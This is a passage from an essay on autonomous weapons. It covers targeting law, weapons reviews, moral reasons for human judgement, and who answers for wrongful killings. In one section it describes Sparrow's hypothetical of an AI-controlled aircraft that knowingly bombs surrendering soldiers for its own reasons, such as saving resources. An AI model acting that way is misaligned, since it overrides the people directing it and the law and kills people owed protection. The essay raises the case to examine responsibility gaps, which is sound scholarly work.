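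In practice, both Scharre and the ICRC allow a single human decision before launch, but they differ about what it has to cover. Both would permit the strike on the twelve tanks and reject the month of patrol. They could disagree about the ten tanks. The ICRC would require the commander to ask beforehand whether the weapon might strike a tank beside a block of flats, and to rule out that strike if the harm would be excessive. Scharre might let the commander count that harm as part of the total harm from a larger attack.

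The text of Article 57 supports Scharre's view that one attack can have many targets. In populated places, though, the Protocol is closer to the ICRC's view. Under Article 51, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military objectives in a city, town or village as one. A commander who sends a weapon to search a town for scattered targets, and makes only one judgement about all of them, risks making the same mistake.

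A more demanding reading would require a person to weigh each killing at the time. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre described a version of this view without adopting it. In that version, perhaps the treaties do not say that humans must make these choices because everyone took it for granted, and states should write it down now that machines could make them instead.

The history of mines is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law requires a person to judge each killing. In 1907, 70 years before Additional Protocol I, states agreed on rules for sea mines that explode on contact. No person chooses which ship sets off such a mine. When landmines later maimed civilians in large numbers, states negotiated restrictions in 1980 and 1996 and a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. If the law had already required a person to judge each victim, it is difficult to see why states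 needed these agreements. There may still be a good moral case for requiring human judgement of each killing.

### Does only the result matter?

At the other extreme, some people hold that the law of war governs effects on the battlefield but not the process that produces them, a view Scharre described in the same interview. They compare autonomous weapons to self-driving cars. If a weapon one day makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, they argue, militaries should use it, and who or what chose the target makes no legal difference. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher say lawyers should ask a related question, which is whether autonomous weapons comply with the rules states use to balance military necessity against humanity. They argue that misapplying those rules would upset the balance.

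A focus on performance can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics who believe that autonomous weapons cannot satisfy distinction because of their basic technical character, so that any use is indiscriminate. That claim is too broad for a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea. The ICRC more narrowly considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. It expects this to apply to weapons that keep learning after activation and to some swarms.

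Much of Article 57 concerns process, which is a problem for the effects view. An attacker who bombs a building without checking what it is breaks the duty to verify, even if the building turns out to be a barracks. Another who takes every feasible precaution may have complied even if the attack kills civilians whom nobody could have expected to be there. Proportionality, too, depends on the harm attackers expect, not the harm that results. A good safety record is evidence about what to expect from a weapon, but somebody still has to apply it to the place and time of the attack.

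The Protocol does not prescribe how people must verify a target or require them to do so with their own eyes. If tested software identifies warships more reliably than a tired crew does, using the software could be a feasible precaution. Scharre's conditions are compatible with this, because they reserve the legal judgement for a person but allow that person to rely on a machine for much of the evidence.

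### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

States have to examine a weapon's performance long before a commander uses it. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review or an Article 36 review. Article 36 is also the name of a British campaign group that works on autonomous weapons, and the group's proposals have no legal force.

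The reviewers look at a weapon's normal or expected use. They check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends on several technical facts. The target profile, the set of features that triggers a strike, has to correspond to real military objectives. The sensors have to detect those features accurately, the software has to respond to them reliably, and the munition has to hit what the software selected.

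The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine with one that targets ordinary utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Merchant ships are unlikely to trigger the submarine weapon, but the truck weapon could easily strike civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A reviewer might approve the submarine weapon and either reject the truck weapon or confine it to places without civilian traffic.

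If engineers change how a weapon selects or engages targets, the state has to review it again. Machine learning makes this awkward, because a weapon that adapts in the field may no longer behave as it did when it passed review.

A weapons review cannot replace judgement about a particular attack, because reviewers work at the design stage and, like designers, cannot know the circumstances in which the weapon will later be used. An ordinary rifle would pass a review, but a soldier can still commit murder with it. Outsiders also have little opportunity to check reviews, because each state reviews its own weapons and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results.

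### Whether the law needs new rules

The ICRC considers these reviews essential but not sufficient, and it wants a new treaty. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes the draft Geneva text as a basis for negotiations but asks for two additions so that the text does more than restate existing law. These are a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Earlier drafts contained the limit on targets, but negotiators removed it.

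Some governments object that a treaty would add nothing because it would only forbid what is already illegal, such as the slaughter of civilians by an autonomous weapon. Turkey goes further and opposes using the Geneva talks as a step towards any binding instrument. It stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control create no standards beyond existing law, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

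Landmines are the best evidence against relying on existing law. As Scharre recounted in the Future of Life Institute interview, militaries could lawfully use mines if they marked the minefields and recorded their locations. In practice, many scattered mines from the air and did neither. The campaign for a ban had to show only that armies were not taking these precautions, not that lawful use was impossible. Autonomous weapons may turn out differently, because militaries have so far used most of them under supervision and against objects such as missiles and radars. But Scharre's conditions also require careful work before every launch, and armies at war neglected such work with mines.

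States disagree about what existing law requires, even about what counts as one attack, which also weakens the objection that a treaty would add nothing. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit an autonomous weapon's targets, how long it may operate, over what area, and how many engagements it may carry out. These limits would make the disagreement matter less without settling it. If a weapon were limited to three strikes in one hour, its commander would have to respect that limit whether a lawyer counted the strikes as one attack or three.

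## Moral reasons for a person to decide

Existing law probably does not require a person to weigh each killing, but there may be moral reasons to require it. Scharre's thought experiment about perfect technology provides a way to test whether each reason would still hold if the machine never made mistakes. Reasons that would still hold do not depend on the state of AI, though other considerations may outweigh them.

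### The singing man and the scouting girl

This test gives different results for two of Scharre's experiences in Afghanistan. In one, which he described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he and two others were patrolling a ridge when an Afghan man came towards them. They could not tell whether he had a weapon under his cloak or was just herding goats. They lost sight of him, and Scharre moved until he could look down on him through a crack in the rocks. The man had his back turned and was talking, perhaps to other fighters or into a radio. Scharre did not speak the language, and he had previously seen someone pretend to herd goats while reporting the Americans' position. He got his sniper rifle ready. Then the man started singing, and Scharre relaxed at once, because an enemy scout was unlikely to sing his report. He watched a little longer and left.

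Scharre uses this story to illustrate the broad understanding of context that AI often lacks. Nobody would think to include singing in a list of targeting criteria. But a machine could in principle make the same inference, and one that understood Pashto would have had better evidence than Scharre did. The story therefore supports having a person as a fail-safe for as long as machines misread people more often than soldiers do.

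The other story opens Scharre's book *Army of None*. In 2004 his sniper team was on a mountaintop on the border with Pakistan, watching routes they suspected the Taliban used, when a farmer spotted them. Scharre told Freethink that they expected fighters to attack, but instead a girl of five or six came out of the village with two goats. She walked around them, glancing at them, and they realised that she was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio.

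In Burt's (2018) retelling in *Book review*, the laws of war made the girl an enemy combatant whom the soldiers were allowed to shoot. More precisely, she was probably a civilian who lost her legal protection while she took a direct part in the fighting. That rule sets no minimum age. The soldiers did not shoot her, and Scharre writes that nobody even suggested it.

Whether this case passes the test depends on whether a mistake means only a breach of the law or any wrongful killing. A machine that always followed the law might still have killed the girl. A machine that never killed wrongfully would not have killed her, but someone would have had to specify which lawful killings are wrong.

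Designers could do this for cases they foresee. The law did not oblige anyone to shoot the girl, so designers could program a weapon never to fire on anyone who looks like a child. That rule would have saved her, but it would not help a person whom soldiers would spare for a reason the designers had not thought of.

### Would machines spare more civilians?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that human soldiers make too many mistakes. Fear and anger lead some of them to commit atrocities, and others shoot too early because waiting could get them killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until the target was confirmed, even if the delay led to its own destruction. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any attack they forbid. He argues that such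 a machine could behave better than people in the same situation, even if it was imperfect. If he is right, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths.

Evidence supports his view of soldiers. According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In an area with daily attacks, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. In both cases, people were interpreting context, as Scharre did on his ridge, but they misread it.

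Scharre thinks the argument is very strong. In the Second World War, bomber crews had to drop huge numbers of bombs to hit one factory, and devastated the surrounding cities. Guided bombs improved precision so much that Americans came to expect drone strikes to kill no civilians. AI could make attacks more precise still, if the military using it wants to spare civilians.

He expects machines to do better at some tasks than at others. Engineers can collect thousands of pictures of people holding rifles or rakes in poor light and test whether software tells the rifles from the rakes better than soldiers do. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

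In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and security in Copenhagen, makes a more general case against relying on people. He argues that critics compare the machine with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research show that people are not like this, especially in combat. They stereotype, cling to first impressions and are overconfident, and stress and lack of sleep make their decisions worse. Heller also thinks the law requires less insight into other people's minds than critics suppose. An enemy in uniform is normally a lawful target whatever he intends, so an attacker mainly has to recognise the uniform.

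Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state that wants to use it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired, responded in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They agree that soldiers are flawed but say the critics' case does not depend on soldiers being good. They object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. For example, he cites a detector that identifies weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty, but the figure comes from a company's promotional video, and the product scans for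 concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. They contrast this with reporting that an operator using the Pentagon's Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

Heller agrees that corporate claims deserve scepticism, but replies that poor data and unrealistic tests are problems for soldiers too, since no exercise can make a soldier fear death as combat does. He sees no moral argument against using a machine if its unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable ones.

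Heller is right that errors can only be judged fairly by comparison, and Schwarz and Renic's doubts about image recognition may soon be out of date. But they are right that a figure from a shopping mall is not evidence about a battlefield, and Heller's own standard would require much better evidence.

Arkin also overlooks an alternative that the philosopher Peter Asaro has pointed out. If software can distinguish farmers from fighters better than a sniper can, the military could have it advise the sniper and leave the decision to fire to him. He could then learn that the girls were holding sickles before he decided. This works only if he listens to good advice and notices bad advice. Heller points out that people sometimes distrust machines for no good reason, and there is a lot of evidence that they also trust machines too much.

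### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought that even a more accurate machine should not decide whom to kill. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that each time the use of force is in question, a human being should "decide afresh whether to cross that threshold". He thought that leaving this decision to a machine may amount to treating the target as an object. He had been less strict in a 2013 UN report, where he wrote that there could even be an obligation to use robots if they complied with the law better than people did.

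His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that others must consider before killing them.
2. Considering it requires some understanding of what it means for a person to die.
3. A machine has no such understanding, however accurately it classifies people.
4. So if a machine alone determines that a particular person will die, nobody has considered that person's worth, and this wrongs them even if the killing is lawful.

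Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by comparing killing to a trial. Due process gives people a right to question whether a rule fits their case and to have other people consider the answer. In his view, a program that produced equally good verdicts would still violate this right, and a state should not take a life without an informed human decision either. The comparison is strained, because the law of war allows human attackers to shoot an enemy soldier in his sleep, without a hearing.

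Some object that dignity is too vague to support a rule. Defense One (2015) noted that there is little consensus on what it means, that plenty of undignified behaviour is legal, and that people trade dignity for security when they let airport staff search them. The four steps avoid some of this vagueness by specifying what the attacker fails to do. The airport comparison is weak because the searches make passengers safer, while the person killed gains nothing.

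The objection from existing weapons is more serious. Heller points out that militaries have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. Crews of B-52 bombers drop bombs from 25,000 feet on people they cannot see. Soldiers fire barrages across an area, and sometimes fire at a suspected position to find out whether anyone is there. During the Cold War, the US Navy's CAPTOR mine detected Soviet submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at any that came within range. In "signature strikes", drone crews have killed unidentified men because the men's behaviour fitted a pattern. Heller argues that if autonomous weapons violate dignity, all of these weapons and practices do too.

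One reply is that some of them do. Heller says that states have used such weapons for decades without significant ethical objection, but there is a ban on anti-personnel mines, and many people have condemned signature strikes. Someone who believes in dignity could consistently object to these practices too.

Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier firing into an area still understands what it means to kill a human being, even without knowing who is there. That may be true, but the commander who launches an autonomous weapon understands it too. If this understanding is enough, dignity requires only that someone who has it approve the attack. Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of these weapons, has acknowledged that one might see the robot as a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who releases it and the people the officer intends to kill.

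Whether approving the attack is enough seems to depend on what makes it permissible to kill the particular person. When a gun such as C-RAM shoots down a mortar shell, it kills nobody, so no one's dignity is at stake. The commander who sends a weapon against twelve tanks on a desert road can consider what it means to kill their crews, as an artillery officer could. Approving the attack seems sufficient unless a crew tries to surrender. CAPTOR is similar, since almost everyone aboard an enemy submarine in wartime is a member of its crew.

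When a weapon searches a town for armed men, whether it is permissible to kill one of them depends on facts about him, such as whether he carries his rifle for the enemy or against bandits, and whether he is trying to surrender. At launch, the commander can approve only a description. If the weapon later kills a man who fits it, no person has made a judgement about that man. Dignity would then require a person to consider each target, with enough time and information to conclude that he should not be killed. An operator who approves 80 targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each, which is hardly enough. The need to judge each person individually is one reason for proposals to ban weapons that target people.

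Heyns would probably have wanted more than this, since he asked for a fresh decision in each instance. But defenders of a rule that strict would have to accept that it also forbids much ordinary artillery fire.

Others think the indignity lies in what victims experience. Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar, cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more from the threat of drones than from the threat of soldiers. Heller answers that those drones had human pilots, and that someone under attack from a distance cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. He adds that some people might prefer the machine because it is more likely to kill them quickly. Heller seems right to reject this view, because an indignity that depends on the victim's knowledge would disappear whenever the victim did not know that a machine had chosen the target.

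### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue, roughly, that justified killing requires the attacker both to choose the right target and to act for the right reasons. If a soldier shoots only lawful targets, but does it because he hates their ethnic group, there is something wrong with what he does even though he makes no targeting errors. A machine does not hate anyone, but it cannot act for good reasons either, because it cannot act for reasons at all. It therefore fails the second requirement even when it kills exactly the right people.

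This argument passes the test, but it requires only someone whose good reasons explain the killing. That could be the commander, so the argument does not obviously require a person at the moment of firing. Heller argues that autonomous weapons decide nothing and only carry out targeting rules that people have set, so a person has decided to kill whenever such a weapon is used. In a later paper with Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins themselves doubted that a weapon could break the relationship between its target and the person who deploys it, unless the weapon were a full moral agent.

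The ICRC has argued that the commander's intent may not be enough, because it covers only a type of target and not each specific attack. Heller replies that the same is true of firing a homing torpedo at whichever submarine it finds.

A general reason can justify each killing if the description of the target contains everything that makes the killing right. The torpedo works as a comparison because "it is an enemy submarine" is usually enough reason to attack any submarine that fits the description. But "he is holding something shaped like a rifle" is not enough reason to kill a man, and when a description falls short in this way, somebody has to supply the rest of the reason for each target.

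Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept that other considerations can outweigh this one. If autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000, they write, this might well override the fact that the weapons did not act for the right reasons. Sparrow also concedes that killing fewer noncombatants would make a strong case for using autonomous weapons. Amoroso and co-authors disagree in a 2018 report on German policy, arguing that human dignity is a reason to forbid the weapons and that no technical improvement can override it.

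Heller says that nobody can refute such a position, because one either accepts its premises or does not. But it is hard to accept when 9,000 civilians would die for the sake of a human decision, since they have dignity too. The choice will rarely be so stark. If the same software could advise a person, insisting on a human decision might make the process slower or more expensive but cause few additional deaths. The moral reason for requiring a human decision could be strong enough to justify those losses even if it could not justify 9,000 deaths.

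### The possibility of mercy

Scharre's team may have had legal permission to shoot the girl, but they chose not to. According to Heller, Asaro and others argue that a human must always be involved in the decision to kill because only humans can choose not to. Its premises are that some lawful killings are better left undone, that nobody can list all of them in advance, and that a machine fires whenever its criteria are met. If they are true, a machine that always complied with the law would still carry out some killings that a person would have refused.

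Mercy requires more human involvement than the other moral reasons do. The person has to see the target, have time to think, and be free to refuse. Approving an attack in advance is not enough, because a commander cannot take pity on someone she does not know is there. Having a person decide is also not enough if she could be punished for refusing to attack a lawful target.

The freedom to refuse also matters outside war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that dictatorships have sometimes fallen because troops refused to fire on protesters, who were their families and neighbours. Other troops have obeyed, as in the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, but replacing troops with machines would remove the chance of refusal.

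Heller objects to relying on compassion for several reasons. The law does not require it, and soldiers who can feel compassion can also feel anger and stress, which he thinks do more harm than compassion does good. Mercy can also have bad results. The girl was informing fighters who could have killed Scharre's team, and an enemy who learns that soldiers will not shoot children has a reason to send more of them. Heller also quotes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that being killed by a person may be worse than being killed by a machine, because the victim knows that the killer could have shown pity and did not.

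The objection about anger is strongest if the person can both spare people and attack them. A military could separate these powers by having software block attacks on anyone it identified as a civilian, while a person could veto any attack it allowed. An angry operator could then refuse to spare anyone, but could not attack people the software had ruled out. This would not work at the speed of missile defence, or where an enemy has jammed communications. It also does not resolve the worry that mercy towards one person may lead to other deaths. Scharre's team risked their own lives, which is easier to defend than risking the lives of others.

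### The burden of killing

Another reason concerns the society that sends people to war. Scharre asked the Future of Life Institute what it would reveal about a society if it fought a war and "no one slept uneasy at night afterwards". The argument behind his question is that killing is grave even when it is justified, that a society that orders killing should feel that gravity, and that it can do so only if some of its members make these decisions and live with them. Better machines would not weaken this argument, which would become stronger the less a war troubled anyone.

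Scharre insists that people who make this argument acknowledge the harm to soldiers. Those who kill may suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from having done or witnessed something they believe is wrong. He also mentions substance abuse, destroyed families and suicide. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his friends from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan still suffer from such injuries. A democracy decides as a whole to go to war, but a very small part of its population bears this harm. Anyone who wants people to remain responsible for killing is asking young men and women to bear it for everyone else.

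It is also uncertain how much of the burden soldiers feel. Heller argues that most people in a firefight are thinking about survival, not about the value of the enemy's life. He cites many studies in which drone operators had much lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. One study found even fewer psychiatric symptoms among pilots who fly inside their aircraft than among drone operators, and another found no relevant difference, so distance does not fully explain the pattern. Heller adds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon could also feel the burden, perhaps especially strongly, because they would know how powerful the weapon is.

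Some people go further and say that those who kill should have "skin in the game", meaning that they should face some physical or psychological risk themselves. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast suggested that the suffering of war may be necessary to make people tired of it. Scharre was sceptical, saying that he often hears this from philosophers but rarely from people who have experienced war up close. He argued that no military has ever tried to make its fights fair, because the purpose of its technology and training is to gain an advantage, and that making war more horrible might not lead to less of it. He also said that American society did not listen to its veterans after Vietnam, though he did not know whether experience of war makes people less willing to support another one.

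Schwarz and Renic say that few, if any, opponents of autonomous weapons require the killer to risk death. Strawser, who has written about acting for the right reasons, has argued that because it is wrong to order soldiers to take unnecessary lethal risks, there is a duty to fight remotely where possible.

Scharre's doubts can be reconciled with his view, also expressed on 80,000 Hours, that people should bear some moral responsibility for killing. Requiring people to suffer so that war stays unpleasant is different from requiring them to decide and accepting that some will suffer as a result. The second view allows a military to do everything possible to protect its soldiers from trauma, short of removing people from the decision altogether.

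Wars might also become more frequent without this burden. Heller finds a related objection to autonomous weapons the most persuasive, namely that democratic governments will find it easier to go to war if fewer soldiers and civilians die. He adds that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. The objection therefore applies to much of modern warfare, but that is not a reason to reject it.

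To accept the burden of killing, people must know that they have ordered a killing and find out what happened, but they need not consider each target. A commander who launches a weapon with no link back and never learns whom it killed has little to be troubled by, so for this purpose the review after the attack may matter more than the moment of firing. Feeling the burden is also different from being answerable for a wrongful killing, since soldiers can suffer over lawful ones.

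It also matters who carries the moral burden. A junior operator who approves targets from a screen may feel guilty about choices that planners, designers and commanders mostly made. If the aim is for a society to accept responsibility for what it has ordered, putting that operator in the loop to feel guilty on its behalf defeats that aim. The leaders who decided to go to war and the commanders who chose the weapon should carry more of the burden.

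## Who answers for a wrongful killing

Many people also want a human involved in lethal decisions so that someone has to explain a wrongful killing and face the consequences. They fear a responsibility gap, in which a wrongful killing occurs but it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of this worry is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows they are surrendering but attacks for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when the AI makes the decision.

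He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then considers three candidates for who could be held responsible and rejects each.

It would be fair to blame the programmers if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts that risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be as unfair as blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

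Militaries prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what the machine does.

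The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could punish it only if it could suffer, in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a moral person at risk.

Sparrow compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to take the blame themselves. Using such a weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer who is blamed for something she could not control. He concedes that accidents happen in every war and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible.

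### Which premise the replies deny

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that punishing a machine makes no sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's picture of the weapon is incoherent and that such weapons are not wrong in principle. One can press the charge of incoherence as a dilemma. If the weapon truly decides for its own reasons, it is hard to see why the weapon is not responsible. If it only carries out what people built and ordered, those people are responsible. Sparrow uses child soldiers as evidence that something can fall between these two cases.

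Other critics argue that blaming the commander is fair. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, points out that soldiers do not fight for purposes of their own, so responsibility in war is always shared between those who kill and those who direct them. His example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who wrote on an army mental health form that he had no interests except killing Iraqis. Green and other soldiers later planned and carried out the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and he shot her parents and six-year-old sister. His leaders neither ordered nor wanted the murders, but Schieman blames them for keeping an obviously dangerous man on duty. Blaming them does not reduce Green's own guilt. In the same way, a commander can be to blame for giving a machine a task it is unfit for.

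The comparison supports blaming commanders who ignore evidence. Green's leaders had plenty, and a commander whose weapon has passed every test may have none.

Sparrow's own analogy with child soldiers also helps his critics. People blame an officer who sends a child into battle with a rifle, even though he can't control whom the child shoots. Sparrow could answer that people blame the officer for using the child, not for the particular death. But the victim's relatives would still know who had made the death possible and why.

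A gap in responsibility then remains only where it was reasonable to use the weapon and it still killed someone wrongfully. Such cases are unlikely to stay common for long, because if a weapon often kills the wrong people, its users will come to expect it, and it will no longer be reasonable to use the weapon in the same way. Frequent software changes weaken this argument, because each new version may fail in a new way.

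Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible but think a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer, signing a "blank check" that accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Consent removes some of the unfairness that troubles Sparrow. It would be reasonable to make the volunteer explain the deaths, apologise and resign. But imprisoning someone for an act they could not have prevented seems wrong, even with their consent.

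Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap in responsibility results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. The law expects commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, so they should not use a system if they cannot understand how it will behave where they mean to use it. He is right about unpredictable weapons, but even a well-understood weapon can have a fault that no reasonable amount of testing would have found.

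### Four kinds of answerability

People in this debate use "responsible" for at least four things. Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted badly. Individual criminal liability exposes a person to punishment for a crime they committed. Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the people under them. State responsibility obliges a country to repair the harm caused by its breaches of international law.

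Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a court can convict a programmer or commander who contributed to an unlawful attack only if there is proof of a guilty state of mind. Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

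The word "will" matters for autonomous weapons because their users mostly know only that harm may occur. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, notes that other international courts have also convicted people for recklessness, which roughly means knowing that something may happen and accepting it. Article 30, as worded, requires more. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one vehicle in fifty is aware of a risk, but does not know that this particular strike will kill civilians.

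Article 28 makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or, in the circumstances, "should have known" of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power. A careless commander can therefore be guilty without intending any crime. But the article applies only if forces have committed a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that command responsibility would never apply to what a robot does by itself, because a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires. It could still apply to a commander who does nothing after learning that one of her officers is deliberately using the weapon against civilians.

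Rethinking SLIC points out that the law of state responsibility, unlike criminal law, does not require a guilty mind. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that the UN's work on autonomous weapons has reaffirmed that states remain responsible for using AI in war. But a state owes reparation only if it has broken a rule.

### One strike and three changes

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack troop carriers on a stretch of road for one hour. The weapon has passed its legal review and realistic tests, and reliable intelligence indicates that no civilians use the road. But a bus turns onto the road. Glare from the wet surface triggers a software fault that nobody has seen before, and the weapon classifies the bus as a troop carrier and attacks it, killing nine passengers.

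The commander has probably done nothing blameworthy, though she owes the families an explanation. She meant to launch the weapon, but she didn't mean to kill civilians or know that she would, so she is not criminally liable under Article 30. None of her subordinates committed a crime, so Article 28 does not apply. The state may not have broken the law either, because the duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible. Nine people had a right not to be killed, and nobody has to answer for their deaths. The same would be true if a well-made shell had gone astray because of a hidden flaw.

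The answers change with the facts:

| Changed fact | Moral blame | Individual crime | Command responsibility | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known defect:** the manual warns about buses on wet roads, and the commander knows that buses use this one | The commander | Possible, depending on how likely she knew the error to be | No | Probably, for inadequate precautions |
| **Ignored warning:** an officer tells her that the weapon is closing on a bus, and she could recall it but does not | The commander | The strongest case, if she believed him | No | Yes, for failing to call off the attack |
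| **Skipped test:** an official cancelled the wet-road trials and certified the weapon anyway, unknown to the commander | The official | Not under Article 30, but perhaps under national law | No | Probably, for an inadequate weapons review |

If the commander knows about the defect, her liability depends largely on how likely it is to kill civilians. If the weapon nearly always attacks buses on wet roads, and a bus passes every ten minutes, she is aware that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. If it makes the mistake one time in fifty, she may be reckless but could well escape conviction under Article 30. If the manufacturer had concealed the defect, it would bear most of the blame.

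Command responsibility may not fit the ignored warning, even though the commander had been told and did not act, because the warning was about a machine rather than a human subordinate. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) treats a commander who knows of an impending violation and lets it happen as directly contributing to it, so a prosecutor would charge her with the crime itself. Vaguer warnings are harder to assess. Human Rights Watch asked whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model.

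The official who skipped the test is perhaps the most culpable person in that version, yet the least likely to face an international court, because he was negligent but did not intend any deaths. But American military law punishes some negligent killings, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed through negligence. The American legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", which would make the officials who acquire a weapon answer for foreseeable failures in its review.

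Crootof opposes making negligence an international crime. She argues that soldiers make lethal mistakes constantly, so the rule would turn almost every commander into a war criminal, and that courts would find it hard to confine the rule to one type of weapon. She also fears that prosecutors would choose cases for political reasons or bring none at all. These are good objections to punishing ordinary carelessness, but they are weaker against a narrow offence of knowingly certifying a weapon without the required tests, because the official would know that the tests had not been done.

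### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof agrees with Sparrow that it can be unjust to punish anyone for what an autonomous weapon does, but she does not conclude that using such a weapon is wrong. She proposes a law of "war torts", modelled on the civil law under which people pay for injuries they cause. States would be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons, so they would have to compensate victims even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. A state could defend itself against a claim by showing that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

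Her reasons resemble those for holding people strictly liable when they use explosives or keep dangerous animals. Victims would struggle to prove which programmer, tester or officer had been careless. Strict liability also shifts the cost of a faultless accident from the victim, who bears it under a negligence rule, to whoever chose the dangerous activity. A state that had to pay for every mistake would have a reason to use such weapons less often and more carefully.

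States sometimes pay without admitting guilt. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting it was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault, and the navy did not publicly punish anyone. Crootof thinks states might accept a duty to pay more readily if it were clearly separate from an accusation of crime.

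Claims would still need a forum. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, so Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of injured civilians. A later article, also titled *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), addresses the wider problem that no one is currently liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, whatever the weapon.

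Her proposal would help the nine families most in the original version of the bus case, where they would otherwise have no claim. But the state would owe them compensation in all four versions, whether the commander had acted reasonably or ignored a warning. Compensation cannot replace an inquiry into who did what, and a rich military might treat it as a routine expense. Sparrow also thinks relatives are owed the reasons for the death, which compensation does not provide.

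### When the wrong person takes the blame

Requiring a human operator can make someone appear responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

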